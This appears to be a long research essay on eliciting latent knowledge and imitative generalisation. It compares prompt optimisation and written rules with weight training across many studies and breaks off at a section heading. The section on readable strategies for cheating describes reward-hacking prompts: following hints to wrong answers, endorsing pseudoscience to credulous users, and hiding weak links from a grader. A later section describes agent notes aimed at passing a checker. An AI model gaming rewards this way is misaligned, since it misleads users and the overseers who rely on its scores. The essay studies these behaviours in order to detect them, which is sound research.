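People might learn more slowly than a network even with good help. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond by predicting what the security cameras would show after each possible plan. Some plans would fool the cameras, and a network that predicts the resulting video correctly must in some sense have information about the trick. The problem is getting the network to report the trick to people who cannot see it on the video. One proposed strategy is to have AI assistants speed up science until people understand everything the network has learned.

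Christiano and colleagues call their counterexample to this strategy "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its weights, while people learn through arguments and experiments that they can follow. The two processes may need different amounts of computation to reach the same knowledge. For example, the researchers compare a more powerful AlphaFold with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They think the second model could well take much more computation to train.

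This is only a possibility. Christiano and colleagues test each strategy against the worst case they can think of, so a counterexample just has to be plausible. They accept that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

They also raise the objection against AI-assisted science, and offer imitative generalisation as a reply. The scheme would search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions, instead of waiting for scientists to find it. They call this even more speculative, and add that even if the search succeeds, the best picture might not include familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. People could then use it to predict the video, but not to say whether the diamond was still in the room.

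The two objections leave little room for a search that is both fast and produces text people can understand. A search that stays close to how people explore is similar to science, and may be slower than gradient descent for the same reason. A search that ranges more widely may find texts written in terms nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues are hopeful that people could understand a good model of the world much faster than they could have discovered it. They suggest that people given the code that runs the universe might need a few years to match it to everyday objects, but perhaps tens of thousands of years to work out the code themselves. The chick-sexing sheet is a small example of the same difference, since students learned in a minute what had taken centuries to find.

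### How GEPA rewrites instructions

Language models have made a version of Christiano's search practical. They are trained on human writing, so most of the edits they propose are ones a person might make. In prompt optimisation, a program improves a language model's performance by rewriting the model's instructions, or prompt, while its weights stay fixed. The prompt corresponds to the background text, and the language model to the reader.

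Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that learns from written records of success and failure. It divides the training examples into a set for learning and a set for comparing prompts, then starts from a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the prompts found so far.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a few examples from the learning set. Record its reasoning, its answers, their scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed to run.
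3. Show all of this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it scores higher than the old one, keep it and score it on the whole comparison set.

When GEPA has used all its allowed attempts, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the comparison set. If the system uses several prompts for different stages of a task, GEPA revises them in turn.

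GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise protects the search from dead ends. Suppose prompt A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 of the comparison set right, prompt B gets 1 and 4 right, and prompt C gets only 1 right. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on some. It keeps B despite its lower average because only B solves question 4. A has the top score on three questions and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average. In one run plotted by Agrawal and colleagues, the search that always revised the best prompt found one improvement, then used up its budget trying to better it.

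The resulting prompts contain advice that a person can follow. One began as a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. The final version explains that the first document often covers only part of the question and that the query should look for what is missing. For example, if the document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

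### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. The GRPO-trained model serves as the baseline network. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task.

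| Task | Before | After GRPO | After GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
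| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks, and about 6 points higher on average. It used most of its attempts to compare prompts, and reached its best performance after learning from between 79 and 737 attempts.

GEPA is probably this efficient because it gets more information from each attempt. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, while a 50-word error message carries about 300, at 6 bits per word. Even if most of those bits are irrelevant, the message may show exactly what to fix. The language model that rewrites the prompt can also propose a general rule after a single mistake, while GRPO has to shift probabilities a little at a time.

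The results are weaker evidence of how the two methods would compare after more training. GRPO improved HotpotQA by only one point and made IFBench slightly worse, so it had hardly learned those tasks. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. GRPO also updated only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money, although updating all the weights gave a similar result. GRPO did best on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), where it gained 10.7 points to GEPA's 4.7. Skill at mathematics may be harder to put into instructions than a strategy for searching documents, but the test has only 30 problems, so the 6-point difference is about two problems.

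Another advantage of readable text over weights is that a different model can use it. Agrawal and colleagues gave the prompts they had found with Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company. Its average score rose by 9 points, compared with 12.2 points from prompts that GEPA had optimised for it. However, *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which machine-optimised prompts often did worse on new models.

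A text can also affect a model in ways that no person would expect from reading it. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and used it to search for harmless-looking additions that would lower scores on AIME 2025. It found a prompt that mixed the normal instructions with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model began ending its responses with the literal words "final answer" instead of a number. A person would find nothing false in that prompt and would ignore the trivia when following it. Imitative generalisation requires its model of the reader to match human answers, which should rule out such reactions wherever the match is good, but GEPA has no such requirement.

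### Readable strategies for cheating

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A strategy for doing this is somewhere in the weights after reinforcement learning, but should appear in the prompt after prompt optimisation. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, which summarises the work, uses the term "legible learning" for methods that store what they learn in a form people can read.

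The experiments used three sets of tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. The first used multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded the model for following the hint when there was one. The second simulated users who asked about false or speculative ideas. Its reward favoured agreeing with users whose history showed they trusted AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical users. In the third, the model built chains of words, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then criticised its own work. A language model graded the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link could lower the score.

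In all three, most prompts that produced frequent cheating also described it. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning. One optimised prompt for the simulated users had the model check a user's history, classify the user as a sceptic or a believer, and then debunk or endorse the idea accordingly. Anyone reading that prompt would see the problem. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they were treating the two kinds of user differently.

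Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions. The score on the flawed reward generally fell, while the model cheated less and did better by the standard its designers cared about. This deletion step is somewhat like the plausibility judgement, Prior(z), in imitative generalisation, but it happens after the search rather than during it. GEPA maximises only the score and has no equivalent of Prior(z).

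Deleting instructions afterwards sometimes left traces. One cleaned prompt still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". This description made the model copy the hinted answer more often when the hint was a fake answer-checking script. Another prompt still recommended words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the model endorse users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Neither passage mentions cheating, so a person would have to know how the model reacts to it to see the danger.

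This legibility came with lower capability in two of the three environments, where no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* suggests that some strategies may be hard to put into words, and that GEPA may also miss good strategies because it makes a few large changes, while reinforcement learning makes many small ones.

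Another experiment helps to separate these explanations. Biddulph and Carroll trained a "teacher" model by reinforcement learning and gave GEPA examples of its behaviour. GEPA then found better prompts, even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning, but this closed only part of the gap. At least that part came from the search, because examples cannot make a strategy easier to express. The rest could have either cause.

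Using a teacher means training the unreadable network before searching for the text. The method could still meet Christiano's condition on training compute if the search adds little to the total.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. On HotpotQA, GRPO hardly improved the model, so GEPA was compared with a weak baseline. A flaw that can be exploited repeatedly for reward gives reinforcement learning a stronger signal, so it may have come closer to its limit in Biddulph and Carroll's tasks. If so, prompt optimisation has a clear advantage when attempts are scarce but may lose it as their number grows.

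### Training a model to write the text

A search for text can apply gradient descent to a model that writes the text, rather than to the text itself. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights to write prompts for another model. The prompt-writing model is given ten of the other model's attempts, each marked right or wrong, and produces a new prompt. Its reward is the other model's accuracy on the same ten questions with that prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the prompt-writing model's weights, while the other model's weights stay fixed. Christiano proposed a learned model of how people explore, whereas this model learns which prompts lead to accurate answers.

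They trained a separate writer for each of three sets of reasoning problems. The other model's accuracy rose from about 35 to 52 per cent on puzzles, from 15 to 27 per cent on difficult multi-step questions, and from 5 to 47 per cent on planning how to stack blocks. On the first two sets, the trained writers' prompts beat those from GEPA, even though GEPA used the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol to revise its prompts. On block-stacking, GEPA reached 51 per cent, and a single prompt from Claude Opus 5, which had no special training, averaged 58 per cent. A better writer can therefore recover much of what an ordinary prompt search misses. The study does not compare these prompts with training the other model's weights, so we cannot tell from it how much of the gap between prompting and weight training would remain.

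Training each writer took 12,800 prompts with ten questions each, or about 128,000 attempts, compared with a few thousand for GEPA, but the trained skill is reusable. The prompts also improved models six times larger than the one used in training, as well as models from other families. When each trained or frontier model revised its own prompts after seeing how they had performed, accuracy rose by at most 3 points on any set.

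Reinforcement learning could also make the text less legible. It usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original way of writing, but Singhal and colleagues set theirs to zero. A writer rewarded only for accuracy could drift towards phrases that work on the other model for reasons people cannot see, as the trivia did on GPT-5 Mini. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* says GEPA is unlikely to produce unreadable prompts unless someone trains the model that writes them to do so. Rewarding accuracy alone would not be training for unreadable text, but it would not prevent such text either.

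### Notes from experience

Agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using tools, can store their experience as text and read it before the next task. This text grows as the agent does more. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one phase of learning and to 195 after the next.

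Part of the new text was a general checklist. Much of the rest was lessons for particular tasks, with exact file paths, error messages and fixes. One lesson gave the location of a web server's files and the response code the automatic checker required. Another listed phrases the checker searched for in a program's output.

These notes are easy to read, and a person can see at once that some of them are about passing the checker rather than running a web server. But they are more like the catalogue of rare chick types than the rule about the bead. The later phase added two lessons and 92 lines. At 46 lines per lesson, notes on 1,000 tasks would fill 46,000 lines, and the agent would need some way to find the relevant ones. A network trained on the same tasks might also memorise such details, but it would not have to read them all before each new task.

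The ARC puzzles need much less text, and a program can check a candidate rule against the example grids. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs a yearly contest on the puzzles, describes two systems that use such checks. Jeremy Berman's system evolves solutions in English, while Eric Pang's evolves Python programs and builds a library of reusable parts. Both generate many candidates, test them on the examples, and revise them until one fits every example.

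Searching at this level can add a lot of accuracy, but it can be expensive. A system from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly refines answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, raised the model's score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost per puzzle rose from 81 cents to about $31. Newer models have since scored higher. In the same contest, the top entry under tight computing limits scored 24 per cent with a method that kept training a network's weights on each new puzzle. The two systems used models and budgets too different for their scores to be a fair comparison of text with weights.

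### When better instructions make things worse

Gains from prompt optimisation often don't transfer from one task to another. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in about 20,000 prompt revisions by three optimisers, including GEPA, across five language models and 11 benchmarks. They had a language model rate each prompt on features such as clarity and irrelevant detail, then measured how accuracy changed when a revision increased each feature.

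Of 60 combinations of feature and task type, 11 were statistically significant, though about three would be expected to be significant by chance. Two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, both for tasks that require following a sequence of steps. In these, revisions that added irrelevant or redundant material were associated with a drop of 6 points, and revisions that asked the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a rise of 6 points. Gong and Wen also report that more complex instructions tended to be associated with lower scores in mathematics, but that pattern was not significant after the correction. The models already got 97 per cent of the mathematics questions right, so revisions had little room to help.

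Optimisers change many features at once, often in response to earlier failures, so these associations do not establish what caused the changes in accuracy. They are consistent with a basic difference between text and weights, which is that the model processes the whole prompt for every question, so an instruction that helps with some questions can interfere with its answers to others.

Optimising a prompt can also make a model worse at meeting requirements that the score doesn't measure. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested three optimisers on tasks with extra requirements, such as citing sources, that did not count towards the score. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that were not in the required format rose from 0.7 per cent to 29.5 per cent under the optimised prompts. The new prompts led the model to reason at length, and it hit the output limit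 before giving an answer in that format. These cut-off answers accounted for 98 per cent of the new failures to cite sources. Among answers in the required format both before and after optimisation, the citation rate fell by only 2 to 3 points.

Those failures are easy to fix by raising the limit or scoring the format, but they also show that a readable text's effects can depend on facts outside it. "Work through the context before answering" is good advice, and a person judging the prompt would have no reason to object to it unless they knew about the limit.

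### What the reader already knows

These studies are limited as evidence about imitative generalisation because they all use a language model as the reader, and most of the knowledge that model draws on is stored in its weights, not written as text. Qwen3 8B could hold 16 billion bits, by Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per weight. A 1,000-word prompt, at 6 bits per word, holds 6,000 bits, less than a millionth of that.

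Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 across the six tasks with its starting prompts and 54.9 after GEPA, so it had more than four fifths of its final score before the search began. Singhal and colleagues found many questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, whatever the prompt, so the weights decided the result on those questions. Removing them cut the training data for some benchmarks by up to half.

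The comparison between GEPA and GRPO is still a fair measure of how much is lost when the last increment of learning is put into words, because both started from the same model. Christiano's conditions, however, apply to everything the system learns from D, which for a subject such as protein structure would include knowledge that took a network most of its training to acquire. An increment may be unusually easy to express, since a short instruction can point to abilities the model already has. For example, an instruction to search for the wider region works only because the model has already learned what a region is and which parishes belong to which region.

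Imitative generalisation is meant to rely on human judgement, so a human reader's unwritten knowledge is acceptable. But a language model's background knowledge comes from ordinary training, which brings in the strange prior that the scheme was meant to avoid.

Biddulph and Carroll found a direct example in an early version of the word-chain task, where the model often left out criticism of its own work even before optimisation. The optimised prompt therefore didn't have to mention this trick, and reading the prompt would not have revealed it. The strategy showed up in the text only after they strengthened the original instructions so that the model criticised itself by default.

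ARC Prize tests models on puzzles made of grids of numbers, without telling them that the numbers stand for colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless referred to the correct colours in its reasoning, which suggests that its training data included a lot of material about ARC. When such a model finds and applies a rule written in English, it may therefore be relying on experience with similar puzzles that a reader of the rule cannot see. ARC Prize concludes more generally that the reasoning of current systems is "tied to model knowledge".

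The best evidence in these studies about knowledge that the reader lacks comes from a smaller experiment by Agrawal and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote programs for a new type of AMD chip, about which it presumably knew little. With up to ten tries per program and feedback on errors, its programs used an average of 4 per cent of the chip's capacity for parallel calculation. Letting it look up the technical manuals raised this to 16 per cent. GEPA used passages from the manuals that matched the errors to write a single prompt, and with that prompt GPT-4o's programs reached 27 per cent without it looking anything up. Text can evidently teach a reader some new technical knowledge. However, GEPA had optimised the prompt on the same programs that it was scored on, and people had already put the knowledge in the manuals into words. Agrawal and colleagues also did not train a network's weights on the same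 programs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the text left out.

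## Predicting from written rules on familiar and on shifted data

Some experiments are closer to imitative generalisation than prompt optimisation is. In these, a language model is given labelled examples and writes rules that might explain the labels, and a reader then predicts new labels from those rules. In several cases, researchers also fine-tuned an existing network, meaning they continued training its weights, on the same examples. This network is the baseline, and how much it outperforms the reader is an estimate of what the written rules leave out.

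### Finding and replacing rules

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure called HypoGeniC. A language model sees a few labelled examples and writes candidate rules. For each training example in turn, the reader, also a language model, predicts the label using each of the best rules so far. If enough rules get the example wrong, the program sets it aside. Once ten have been set aside, the language model writes new rules to explain them. The program keeps the best rules, old or new, up to a limit of 3 or 20.

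A new rule has had few chances to prove itself, so the program ranks rules by

reward = accuracy + α√(ln t / n),

where t is the number of training examples so far, n is the number used to test this rule, and α controls how much the program favours rules with few tests. Suppose α is 0.5 and 100 examples have gone by. An old rule that was right on 70 of them has a reward of 0.70 + 0.11 = 0.81. A new rule that was right on 6 of its first 10 has a reward of 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so it ranks higher and gets more tests. If both rules keep the same accuracy for another 40 examples, the new rule's reward falls to 0.76 and the old rule's to 0.79. The program may then drop the new rule.

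Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of predicting from the final list. In one, the reader picks the rules relevant to a case and applies each one. The program then adds up the votes, weighting each rule by its accuracy in training. A case might be a hotel review, such as this invented one: "The most wonderful hotel in Chicago! We came for my sister's wedding."

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Vote |
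|---|---|---|
| Genuine reviews mention the reason for the stay | 0.75 | Genuine |
| Fake reviews are full of superlatives | 0.65 | Fake |
| Fake reviews make no comparison with earlier stays | 0.60 | Fake |

"Fake" scores higher, 1.25 to 0.75. But if the reader decides that the third rule is irrelevant to such a short review, "genuine" scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, so a person could read all three rules and still not know which prediction to expect.

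The choice of weights also affects the prediction. If the rules make their mistakes independently, and equally often on both kinds of review, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by accuracy/(1 − accuracy) for each vote. That gives 3 for "genuine" and 1.86 × 1.5 = 2.79 for "fake", so "genuine" wins narrowly even with all three rules. Weighting by accuracy gives a rule no better than a coin toss half the weight of a perfect one, when it should get none. Some of the accuracy lost in these experiments may therefore come from how the program combines the rules, not from putting them into words.

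Like GEPA, HypoGeniC has no equivalent of Prior(z). Zhou and colleagues warn that the method could endorse stereotypes if the data seem to support them. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a successor that runs formal statistical tests on its hypotheses, on the grounds that predictive accuracy is weak evidence. The tests should remove more of the rules that fit by luck, but they would not remove a rule like "huskies stand on snow", which holds in the training data.

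### Scoring texts on named concepts

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea behind the bird classifiers to text. Its text bottleneck model starts with no concepts. GPT-4 is shown examples that the current model gets wrong and proposes a concept that would separate them, along with a question and a guide to answering it. For example, a model whose only concepts are food and atmosphere cannot tell a five-star restaurant review from a three-star one that praises both but complains about the short menu, but it can once "menu variety" is added.

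GPT-4 then answers the question for every text, and the program converts the answers to +1, 0 or −1. A weighted sum of these scores gives the prediction. The program keeps a concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of the training examples, and stops after 30 rounds.

Ludan and colleagues used 250 training examples for most tasks. They compared the bottleneck with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4 answering directly after seeing up to ten examples.

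| Task | Text bottleneck | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Gap in points | GPT-4 with up to ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment (average of three) | 89.6% | 90.0% | 0.4 | 84.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 86.4% | 0 | 86.8% |
| Purpose of a scientific citation | 72.4% | 76.4% | 4.0 | 68.8% |
| Topic of a news story | 86.0% | 90.4% | 4.4 | 90.8% |
| Partisan news | 80.4% | 85.2% | 4.8 | 80.8% |
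| Category of a patent | 46.4% | 60.4% | 14.0 | 47.4% |
| Fake news | 75.5% | 95.0% | 19.5 | 84.2% |

The gap is tiny for sentiment and large for patents and fake news. A fairer baseline might widen it, since the bottleneck used GPT-4 while the fine-tuned network was the older GPT-3.5.

The last column helps locate the loss. On fake news, GPT-4 scores 8.7 points lower when it must go through the concepts than when it answers directly, so the bottleneck itself removes useful information. On patents, the two GPT-4 scores are almost the same, so the concepts seem to have added little to what GPT-4 already knew, while fine-tuning taught GPT-3.5 a good deal.

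Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment suits the design because a reviewer's opinions of the food, service and price roughly add up to an overall opinion. Fake news is different because whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, which a weighted sum cannot represent. GPT-4 also scored some concepts inaccurately. The median correlation between its scores and those of human annotators was 0.81 for restaurant reviews and 0.32 for fake news. One concept was whether the facts in a story could be checked, and GPT-4 rated them as checkable without access to any outside source.

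The good results on sentiment may be partly misleading. Three of the researchers inspected the concepts for six datasets and found that 15 per cent just restated the prediction task. For example, one of the most useful concepts for predicting a restaurant's star rating was whether the customer recommended it, which is nearly the same question. People could easily read a background text full of such concepts, but they would learn very little from it.

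The design can also reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, some concepts concerned only one of the two sentences. Earlier researchers had found that people who wrote examples for such datasets left clues to the answer in a single sentence. A network can use the same clues, but here they appear by name in the list of concepts.

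Two related designs from 2024 also replace numerical features with text. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, the parameters of a statistical model include statements such as "asks about COVID symptoms", each of which is true or false of a given text. The models can group texts, classify them or track them over time. The researchers tested their search for these statements on problems where they already knew the best ones, so the results show how well the search recovers known statements but don't compare those statements with a neural network.

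*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about passages of language to predict brain activity in people who heard or read them. Training consists of choosing the questions, and a short list of them predicted brain activity significantly better than an established interpretable method. This comparison does not show how far either method is from an unrestricted network.

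The number of answers needed from a language model limited the early experiments. A bottleneck with 30 concepts needs about 30 answers for each text, or 30 million for a million texts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) says this is why Ludan and colleagues used so few examples. *ClinStructor* (2025) extracts all the features from doctors' notes in one step. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to find and label concepts, without human labels or a large model's annotations, and keep adding important concepts until the list is complete. Methods like these, which need less computation, could make it practical to learn from much larger datasets, where networks have their greatest advantage.

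### How the gap changes with more data

Zhou and colleagues compared rules with two networks, RoBERTa and the larger Llama-2-7B, each fine-tuned on 200 examples and then on 1,000. One task used invented data in which customers always buy shoes that match their shirts. The other three were to spot fake hotel reviews, pick which of two headlines got more clicks, and pick which of two tweets by the same author on the same topic got more retweets. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

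| Task | Best rules, up to 200 examples | RoBERTa, 200 | RoBERTa, 1,000 | Llama-2-7B, 200 | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe colour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 75.3 | 84.0 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| Headlines | 63.7 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 49.7 | 60.0 |
| Tweets | 62.7 | 50.7 | 62.0 | 50.3 | 51.3 |

With 200 examples, both networks perform at about chance level on headlines and tweets, and the rules lead by 12 to 14 points. With 1,000 examples, the rules' lead over the better network shrinks to 3.7 points on headlines and 0.7 on tweets. These small leads may not be real, because each score for the rules comes from 300 test cases and sampling error could move it by about 5 points either way. On fake reviews, the better network leads the rules by 13.4 points with 200 examples and by 17 with 1,000.

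The comparison uses the rules' best scores across all the readers, settings and amounts of data that Zhou and colleagues tried, which favours the rules, but the networks had up to five times as many examples. More examples might not have helped the rules much, because the rules' accuracy on the real tasks sometimes peaked at 25 or 100 examples and then fell. The image classifiers in *Language in a Bottle* followed a similar pattern. The written concepts beat an unrestricted classifier by 11.7 per cent when each class had one photograph, and the two were about level when there were more.

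A simple explanation for this pattern is that a sensible written rule draws on what people already know, which helps a lot when there are few examples to learn from. With more examples, a network can also learn from many weak clues that a short list of rules leaves out. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fake reviews differ from genuine ones largely in individual word choices, which fine-tuned networks can learn more easily than a language model can describe.

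Zhou and colleagues argue that the rules are better than these scores suggest. If someone who knew the answers picked the best rule for each case, accuracy would average 88.6 per cent on fake reviews, 84.1 on headlines and 88 on tweets. However, this is a very easy test when there are only two possible answers. If three people each tossed a coin, at least one would be right 87.5 per cent of the time.

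Accuracy also depends heavily on which model reads the rules. GPT-3.5 scored 57.3 per cent using its own rules for fake reviews, while Claude 2.1 scored 75.3 per cent using rules GPT-3.5 had written. So a better reader can recover accuracy that the text seemed to lack, though some of the gain may come from knowledge in the reader's weights.

Imitative generalisation is meant for datasets with billions of examples, but these experiments used at most 1,000. A run of HypoGeniC with GPT-3.5 cost $2.05 on average for at most 200 examples, or at least a cent per example. At that rate, one pass through a billion examples would cost more than $10 million. The trend from 200 to 1,000 examples gives no reason to expect a short list of rules to predict as well as a network after a billion examples.

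### Rules for numbers and X-rays

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) treats a written description as all of a model's learned parameters. One language model, the learner, makes predictions from the description. Another, the optimiser, receives ten examples at a time, along with the learner's predictions and the correct answers. It then explains what went wrong and rewrites the description.

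The first test used 100 points scattered around the line y = 3x + 4. The learner began by guessing. After the first batch, the optimiser proposed a straight line, and in later batches it adjusted the slope because the predictions were too low or too high. With points from a curve, it usually tried a straight line first and then switched to a quadratic formula. In one failed run it never switched, and spent every remaining step adjusting a line that could not fit. Someone reading the log could see what had gone wrong, but the search had no way to correct it.

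In another run, the task was to separate two groups of points. The optimiser's first description put the boundary at x = 0, which separated them perfectly, but further revisions turned it into a deep decision tree that was harder to read.

In a more realistic test, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o learn a written description of pneumonia from 100 chest X-rays. Using the description, GPT-4o classified 74 per cent of 100 new X-rays correctly, compared with 48 per cent when it saw the training examples but wrote no description. Half the images showed pneumonia, so 48 per cent is no better than guessing. Writing a description clearly helped GPT-4o, but the comparison did not include a neural network trained on the same X-rays.

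Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their results vary a lot between runs and that their tasks are small, with fewer than 200 training points and usually only two numbers per point. Language models also make arithmetic mistakes, so a model with the right formula can still give the wrong number. A calculator would fix those mistakes without making the text harder to read.

### Rules that researchers planted in the data

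A poor score on a real task could mean that no good rule exists in words or that the search failed to find one. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by generating data from known rules. An easy version of its college admissions task admits every student with an A in maths and rejects the rest. Harder versions add more conditions, require two conditions at once, flip some labels at random, or include irrelevant facts about the students. In other tasks, the texts only hint at the relevant facts. For instance, a tweet might describe its author's reaction to a court decision instead of naming a party.

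The best combination of model and method recovered 93.8 per cent of the true rules in the basic cases but 38.8 per cent in the hardest. The researchers could state these rules in English, so most of the loss must come from searching for them. Similar failures probably cause some of the gap on real tasks, and better models may reduce that gap. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) notes that research on generating hypotheses has no widely recognised set of tasks, which makes it hard to tell how fast the methods are improving.

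Recovering a rule also may not fully recover the ability to predict. In one *HypoBench* task, the data come from a formula that gives each political opinion its own weight for each party. The matching English rule says that people who hold certain opinions are likely to vote Democratic. It leaves out the weights, so a reader would have trouble predicting the vote of someone whose opinions favor different parties.

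### Accuracy on shifted data

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether rules hold up better than networks under distribution shift, using hotel reviews from four cities and from different websites. Both the rules and the networks had learned only from reviews of Chicago hotels, with at most 200 training examples.

| Predictor | Familiar reviews | Shifted reviews | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
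| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 88.7% | 78.7% | −10.0 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 84.0% | 73.0% | −11.0 |
| Rules, with Claude 2.1 as reader | 70.0% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| Rules, with Mixtral as reader | 63.0% | 64.7% | +1.7 |
| Rules, with GPT-3.5 as reader | 57.3% | 60.7% | +3.4 |

The networks lost 10 or 11 points, while the rules lost none. Claude's rules went from 18.7 points behind Llama-2-7B to 4 points behind, and moved slightly ahead of RoBERTa. Supporters of the proposal would hope for this pattern. A rule about whether the writer gives a reason for the stay applies in any city, whereas a network can learn words that are common in fake reviews of Chicago hotels but may mean little elsewhere.

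Even so, the better network remained ahead on the shifted reviews, so accuracy alone would favor the rules only if the shift were larger. This shift was fairly mild, since every text was still a hotel review and the labels meant the same thing. Zhou and colleagues did not test the networks trained on 1,000 examples on the shifted reviews, so it is unknown whether the extra data made those networks more robust or more dependent on patterns specific to the training reviews.

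*Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to five datasets, which covered hotel reviews, stories written by people or by AI, pairs of persuasive texts, and online posts by people who might be under stress. The shifted versions came from other websites, forums or AI models. With Llama-3.1 70B as the reader, the best rules averaged 80.3 per cent on both familiar and shifted data. With GPT-4o mini, they averaged 74.7 per cent on familiar data and 79.8 on shifted data. Rules are unlikely to become truer when the data change, so some of the shifted sets were probably easier.

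These results suggest that the stability of rules extends beyond hotel reviews. On shifted data, the best rules beat a prompt containing three examples by an average of 9 points. But Liu and colleagues compared the rules only with language models given either no rules or a few examples, so we don't know how much a fine-tuned network would have lost on the same shifts.

Liu and colleagues also tested something close to a human prior by giving the rule-writing model summaries of up to ten research papers on each subject and having it revise its rules using both the papers and the data. Compared with rules from the data alone, this raised accuracy on shifted data by an average of 3.9 points for hotel reviews, persuasion and stress, but lowered it by 13.6 points for AI-written stories, probably because researchers had published little about how a person could recognise such stories. On familiar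 data, rules from the data alone were sometimes the best.

Xiao and colleagues give a cleaner example of the effect of a prior. They took points from a sine wave, with x between −3 and 3, and asked for predictions outside that range, a task neural networks are known to do badly. Without a hint, GPT-4o described the points as a straight line. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the data looked periodic, it learned a good description of the wave and continued it much better than a neural network did. The same sentence helped Llama-3 much less. The benefit also depended on the hint being true, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data themselves.

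### People as readers

In all of these tests on shifted data, the reader was a language model. Liu and colleagues also recruited 60 people online and gave some of them three written rules. Each person judged 14 texts and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. The rules raised accuracy at recognising AI-written stories from 58.9 to 73.1 per cent, and fake hotel reviews from 57.1 to 64.6 per cent. Those given the rules reported using at least one in over 90 per cent of their decisions. The rule they used most for the stories was that human writing is more conversational and AI writing more formal.

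This is direct evidence that a machine can find rules in data that improve human predictions. But the study was small, and Liu and colleagues chose the three rules by hand from those that had mattered most to the model's accuracy. People with three rules still scored about 20 points or more below what fine-tuned networks reached on a similar set of hotel reviews. More rules, more practice or help in deciding which rules applied might have narrowed that gap. The experiment compared people with and without rules but did not compare their accuracy before and after a shift, so the advantage of written rules on shifted data has yet to be measured with human readers.

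## Using and judging a text too long for one person to read

The written rules in those experiments would fit on a page or two, but a background text that competed with a large network might run to billions of words. People would have to use and judge it without reading it all.

### Finding the relevant passages

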